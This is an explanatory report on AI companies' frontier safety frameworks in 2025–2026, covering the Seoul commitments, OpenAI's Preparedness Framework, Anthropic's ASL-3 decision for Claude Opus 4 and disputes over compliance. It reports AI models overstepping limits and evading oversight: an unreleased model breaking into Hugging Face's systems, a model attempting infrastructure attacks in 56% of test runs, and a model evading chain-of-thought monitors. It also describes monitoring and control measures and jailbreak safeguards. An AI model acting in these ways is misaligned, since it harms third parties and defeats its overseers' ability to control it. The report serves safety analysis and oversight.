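# Frontier safety frameworks in 2025: adoption, first use and passage into law

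## What the frameworks contain, who published one, and how OpenAI revised its own

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. The abilities could lead to harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The number of companies with a framework reached twelve in 2025. That year Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stronger set of safeguards it calls ASL-3, the first time a framework had led to such a step. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York also began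 to require frameworks from large developers.

A typical framework centres on a conditional rule. The company describes in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. If tests show that a model has reached it, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it releases the model or, in graver cases, before it develops the model further. These safeguards protect against misuse by customers, harmful action by the model itself, and theft of the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the company's protections.

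The rule is appealing partly because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come can both accept it without first settling their disagreement. It requires little of a company until tests find a dangerous capability. But it works only if the tests detect that capability when it is present and the company has developed its safeguards by the time it needs them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic released the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the published documents. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a "beta" version that limited deployment or development based on a model's level of risk, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database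 of AI laws and policies.

### The Seoul commitments and who kept them

Only a few companies had safety frameworks before May 2024, when sixteen companies signed a shared set of commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. The UK government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and to explain what it would do if a model met them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds, and to publish its framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments specified what a framework should contain but let each company choose its own thresholds, and therefore how cautious to be.

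Some companies had little left to do before the Paris summit. OpenAI had published its framework in 2023 and cited it in a progress report dated a few days before the summit (OpenAI, 2025). xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, had only a draft ready in time.

By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two signatories are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax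 and Zhipu) had published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not signatories.

Even twelve out of twenty slightly overstates the result, because the documents are so uneven. METR identified nine elements and recorded which ones each company's document contains.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
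| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for stopping deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
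| A procedure for updating the document | 12 | none |

The frameworks of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. The rarest element is trying to draw out everything a model can do. A company that doesn't do this may conclude that a model is below a threshold when it is above it. Three of the twelve companies' frameworks have no capability thresholds, so they lack the condition that the conditional rule depends on.

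METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade it, so an entry in the table can cover very different degrees of commitment. Amazon commits to applying "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Companies also define the same labels differently. OpenAI rates a model High if it can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and reserves Critical for new kinds of threat or for a model that completes the whole process unaided. Microsoft already rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon.

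The companies agree more on which risks to worry about. Their frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere's framework instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not the catastrophic kind that concerned the other companies.

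### OpenAI's second version

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version is a useful example because it covers the whole process from testing to decision, and because OpenAI has since had to apply even its highest threshold.

The first step is to choose what to track. "Severe harm" here means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk from it meets five criteria:

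- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: there is a believable scenario in which the harm reaches the scale just given.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm strikes at once, or nothing feasible can undo it.

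Three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help |
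| Cybersecurity | Automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

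When a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must protect the weights and have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. For cybersecurity it must do both, and must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour when it uses the model on a large scale inside the company. For self-improvement the table of duties lists only security controls. When a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified them. It wrote that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it got one.

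OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model. For each test, it chooses beforehand a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get round refusals, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

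For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report describing how the harm could occur, which safeguards block each path, how well those safeguards work, and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

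The decision depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure or standard of proof for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, calls the structure more sensible than that of 2023 and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that without a stated level of assurance, the text "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right as a description of the wording. The procedure requires OpenAI to write down its reasoning and show it to a committee, which has some value, but the text would do little to stop leaders who wanted to release a model.

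### Three disputed changes

The first version treated persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe, as a separate risk category, but the second dropped it. OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need answers from society at large. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, OpenAI said it would address persuasion by limiting political campaigning and investigating influence operations. However, a definition based on deaths and financial damage almost inevitably excludes a manipulated national election, and usage rules do not commit the company to measuring the ability before it becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind and Nvidia both include manipulation in their frameworks.

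Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to a change that the company had left out of its announcement: it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose.) Under the new rule, which is in a footnote, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that OpenAI has found to be below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. OpenAI was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up, and most variants of a harmless model are presumably harmless too. But companies normally find out whether capability has risen by testing, so a company that waits for a reason to test may miss an increase.

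Then there is the clause about competitors, section 4.3. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. Such a promise can give way just when it is needed, since one careless company loosens the obligations of the next. OpenAI saw this coming and attached conditions. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if:

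- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back that up.

These conditions partly answer the objection, because they rule out a silent reduction and set a floor. But the floor is the rival's level of protection, so if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective. OpenAI also judges for itself whether overall risk rises. It would argue that once one dangerous model is on the market, a second adds little risk, and every other company could argue the same. Each could be nearly right, and the public would end up with several dangerous models. The Seoul signatories had promised to hold risk below a threshold, whereas under section 4.3 the requirement can change depending on what competitors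 do.

A passage in section 4.2 weakens the conditions further. In its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning comparable models from other companies and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A rival's release can therefore influence a decision without OpenAI invoking section 4.3, and the passage does not require OpenAI to acknowledge anything publicly.

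### From version 2 to the rewriting of 2026

For a year OpenAI did not change the text of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet its new legal duties in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026).

Two events that summer put more strain on it. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

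On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would change the framework itself. Press reports called this a rewriting, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says more mildly that the company "will evolve" the document to cover training as well as deployment. The reason is that Version 2 is mostly about the decision to release a model, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release. OpenAI had also not been monitoring the model responsible, because, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

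OpenAI had by then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also required monitoring during such training, and during evaluations with tools, for models at or above the level of Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

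Accounts differ on who at OpenAI was looking after the framework at this point. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and chained them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Its evidence included a test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave a model very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.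 OpenAI released Astra two days later.

Whether this satisfied version 2 depends on how strictly one reads it. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can fairly say that it specified them in August, stopped whatever fell short and released the model only afterwards. But some development of a possibly Critical model continued while the company was still working out the requirements, and the update it had expected to make before reaching Critical had not appeared. The evidence for the safeguards is also mixed. They rely partly on monitoring the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than Sol and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to.

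OpenAI published further parts of its new approach in the autumn. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was "working on a framework" to codify the practice.

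OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides the safeguards by stage: research, use inside the company, and release to the public. Models are now trained without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that research jobs also have a mechanism that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are more concrete than most of version 2's provisions for the period before release. However, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December 2026, so the thresholds and the committee procedure are still those of April 2025, and the new rules for training are in posts on the company's website.

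## How Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stronger set of safeguards, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline that had applied to all its earlier models. It activated ASL-3 because it could not show that Opus 4 was safe without the stronger safeguards. It had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and it never did so afterwards.

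### The threshold and the burden of proof

The threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Significance is judged against what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2023.

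Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models distinguishes two kinds of threshold test. Any model above the threshold should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is hard enough that a model that passes it is probably above the threshold. Rule-out tests are often automated question sets, while rule-in tests usually require trials with human participants. If a model passes the rule-out tests but no one has shown that it would pass the rule-in tests, it could be on either side of the threshold.

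The framework already specified what to do in that situation. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It had to map the likely routes to harm, test versions of the model without safety training, allow for the tools a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It also had to check that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4.

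Anthropic's own rule required ASL-3 once the company could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. The step was therefore less voluntary than it sounded in Anthropic's announcement, which called it precautionary and said the framework allows the company to err on the side of caution. The company had made a voluntary decision earlier, after releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose then to prepare ASL-3 for its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Preparing early mattered because testing takes longer as a model approaches a threshold. A company that waited for a clear result before building its safeguards would have to delay the release or go ahead without them.

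Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including versions that would not refuse harmful requests. It compiled the scores achieved by any version into a report, which a separate team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the framework, then made the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the directors, also received the report. Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results.

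### The planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

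The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. The uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. For Sonnet 3.7, regraded by the same standard, it had been 1.53 times. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

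The measured ratio of 2.53 put Opus 4 on the acceptable side of the lower line, 2.8. But the groups were small and the margins wide. Taken at face value, the ± figures mean the true average could be anywhere from 12% to 38% for the control group and from 50% to 76% for the Opus 4 group. The ratio could then be as low as 50 ÷ 38, or about 1.3, and as high as 76 ÷ 12, or about 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires the two averages to be off in opposite directions at once. Still, the range extends past both of Anthropic's lines, and 2.53 is too close to 2.8 to show that the model was *sufficiently far* below.

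The trial could also hardly have reached the upper threshold, an uplift of 5 times, unless the control group had done worse. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used the model would have meant an uplift of only 4 times. The trial was therefore better suited to ruling out the danger than to confirming it, though the actual result was inconclusive.

The design could have led Anthropic to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, which requires materials, persistence and practical skill, so uplift on paper probably overstates uplift in reality. Anthropic acknowledged this but used a similar limit anyway, to be conservative. All the participants' plans also contained critical failures. However, a real attacker could spend far longer than two days with the model.

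### Evidence on both sides

Anthropic's other tests for this threshold disagreed with one another.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules the danger out, above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
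| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching it |

The virology tasks raised the most concern. They required a model to work through a long process with software tools, and Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one and in the undecided zone on the other. The results on the 33 questions were less concerning, because Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18. But people graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. The questions with images were saturated, meaning that Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts and the test could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. They also tested only knowledge, so a high score doesn't establish that a model would help a beginner make a weapon.

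Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models for three days. They concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside partners reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

The evidence doesn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it is clearly too weak to show that the model was far below it, so ASL-3 was the right result under the rule.

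The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to defend from the numbers. It scored in the undecided zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's procedure called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in line, but a model that stays under ASL-2 is supposed to meet the stricter standard of being ruled out. By the same arithmetic as before, Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.4 times, and the participants had used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one released. The clearest evidence separating the two models was the judgement of Deloitte's testers, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. They may well have been right, but this means the boundary between ASL-2 and ASL-3 depended heavily on expert opinion.

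Almost all of this evidence was about biology, although the threshold covers four types of weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and shared only general findings with the company.

Anthropic could rule out ASL-4 more easily, because that threshold concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. An expert who spent two days with the models found that Opus 4 could do little more for specialists than Sonnet 3.7 could.

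### What Anthropic switched on

ASL-3 has one set of measures against misuse and another against theft. The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, language models that screen what users type and what Claude writes, and block harmful material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, legitimate uses close to the prohibited ones, and clearly harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

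The safeguards are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get round a system's protections. Anthropic focused on these because experts had advised that a model would contribute most to a weapon through repeated help over a long period. A universal jailbreak would let an attacker keep getting that help, while a single answer would be of little use.

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to catch everything, so it added other layers:

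- Slower and more accurate monitoring systems review conversations afterwards.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks.
- Specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation.
- When a new jailbreak appears, staff generate many variations of it and retrain the classifiers, within days or weeks.

Organisations with a legitimate need, such as research in a neighbouring field, can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic vets applicants first and keeps monitoring their use.

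In an early test, Anthropic repeated its set of plainly harmful biology requests with the new safeguards on. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer that Opus 4 had given without them. But the test used simple, single requests rather than determined attacks. The bug bounty and other adversarial testing had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it knew how to fix.

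The company introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. In May 2025 this control was still preliminary.

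According to the announcement, the measures did not aim to address dangers unrelated to CBRN weapons, to stop jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The security controls were meant to resist criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not a state that specifically targeted Anthropic or insiders with privileged access to the weights. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders eight days before the launch, which drew complaints. Theft by a capable state would also have defeated the protections against misuse, because the classifiers are not part of the weights.

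Anthropic has kept the system running and extended the testing. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that by October 2026 it had built an automated tool for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties of that spring and summer. The goal was for the tool to find at least as much as all the outside participants combined, and the company marked this as achieved. There is also some evidence of real attempts at misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported such work. These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but they can't show how many it misses.

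### A test in the laboratory

The planning trial did not show whether a model helps people do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus, using harmless materials. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

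The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 did so with the models (5.2%) and five of 76 without (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required exact specifications, and the participants were too inexperienced to notice.

People who had the models did somewhat better on the finer measurements. They did better in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group, and they got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker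 evidence than the main result.

That low completion rate is the study's chief weakness. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its results make a very large effect on beginners unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

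Anthropic's limit of 2.8 applies to a ratio of grades for written plans, while the upper limit of 2.62 applies to a ratio of success rates at the laboratory bench, so the lower figure does not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The planning trial can show that a model improves what people know and how they organise it. The laboratory trial can show whether that knowledge leads to practical success, and in mid-2025 it mostly did not. Neither trial covers the whole process, because the laboratory participants were given equipment and materials and never had to combine the tasks into one project. They could also choose among several companies' models, so the result does not measure the effect of Opus 4 in particular.

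The laboratory evidence makes it more likely that Opus 4 was below the threshold in May 2025, but it doesn't show that the decision to strengthen safeguards was a mistake. Anthropic had to decide before the trial began. Unnecessary safeguards would only use some computing power and block some legitimate questions, while missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, more capable models had replaced those in the trial.

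### Other companies reach the same point

OpenAI was next, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High, the lower of its two thresholds, in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, it said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level.

Google DeepMind's framework handles uncertainty differently, by setting early-warning levels below its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning level for cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, reached the early-warning level for CBRN weapons. Google did not conclude that either model had reached the full threshold. An early warning gives a company time to prepare, as Anthropic's decision after Sonnet 3.7 did, but it also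 allows the company to release a model before settling whether it has reached the full threshold.

None of the three companies announced that a model had definitely crossed a threshold. Their frameworks had described thresholds as points that tests would detect, but in practice the companies acted when they were unsure whether a model had crossed one.

### What happened to ASL-3 and the promise to pause

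Anthropic came to see this doubt as a flaw in the framework's design. It completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its explanation described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but uncertain results were weak evidence that they should.

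Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic promises that, whatever competitors do, it will maintain or improve them for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The threshold no longer mentions radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The version of the policy in force when Opus 4 came out still required the company to pause training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was ready. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable future models mainly if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have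 strong safeguards of their own.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be no safer. That is a serious point, but the new promise has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause about competitors, because it stops holding when rivals are careless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. This is true, but it also shows that the earlier promise guaranteed little.

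The Opus 4 decision helps explain the change. Assuming a model was dangerous when tests left doubt was practical in 2025 because the required safeguards were nearly ready and, by Anthropic's account, came at a reasonable cost. At higher levels, the company thought it might be unable to build the required safeguards alone, so the same rule could have forced it to stop work because of an inconclusive test.

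Later revisions softened the tone but did not restore the obligation to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. On 8 July, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the listed situations. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 allows such a pause but does not require one outside the situations tied to competitors.

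## Checking whether companies kept to their frameworks

Each company decides for itself whether it has followed its framework. Outsiders checking this have to rely on the published text and whatever the company discloses about its models. They mostly compare what the company did with the exact promise in the version in force at the time, and the wording often doesn't settle whether the company kept that promise.

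Critics tend to use "broken promise" to mean any of three things. The company may have done something its framework ruled out. It may have weakened the promise before it fell due, and so never breached it. Or the promise may have been so vague from the start that hardly any conduct would violate it. Enforcing the text helps only in the first case.

Many of the complaints come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose public dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In February 2025 the group reported that most of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every component of their promise (The Midas Project, 2025). The test was strict, and it put companies that fell short by different amounts on the same list. Mistral had no framework, while Meta's contains all nine of the elements that METR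 looked for.

### xAI and Google

xAI (2025) wrote in its draft framework of 10 February 2025 that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", or by 10 May. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the company had missed that date. The finished version is dated 20 August.

xAI missed its own date, but whether it broke a promise is debatable, because "plan to" expresses an intention. The complaint that it broke the Seoul commitments is stronger, because they required a framework with thresholds by February. xAI's draft had placeholders instead, such as "X%" for a virology test, with 15% as an example, and the company expected to apply the draft only to models that were not yet in development.

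In July, before publishing the finished version of its framework, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It is hard to call this a breach of the draft, because xAI had said there only that it "may publish" test results when it released major models.

In the August version xAI (2025) finally set limits, including a commitment to deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of these disputes. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model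 designed for coding.

The sentence that sets the limit has no exception for coding models. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts as an agent. xAI had allowed in its February draft that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks on one test, so it may never have meant its limits to be absolute. Still, if Gallagher's figure is right, this is the clearest breach among these disputes, because xAI had set a numerical limit. The limit was also lenient. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher puts at 49%, just inside the limit.

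Google's disputes are about when it must test a model and what it must publish. In April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a first report later that month, which the journalist Garrison Lovely described as light on details.

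Outsiders can see little of whether a company has kept to its framework, as a dispute from February 2026 shows. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That month Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If Google ran the additional evaluations, it may well have kept its promise to evaluate the update, but the public had no way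 to check.

### Anthropic's changes before Opus 4

Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to define ASL-4, the level of safeguards above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had not published the full definition when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. When Lovely (2025) asked about this for *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original commitment also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching those thresholds, and that these were still missing.

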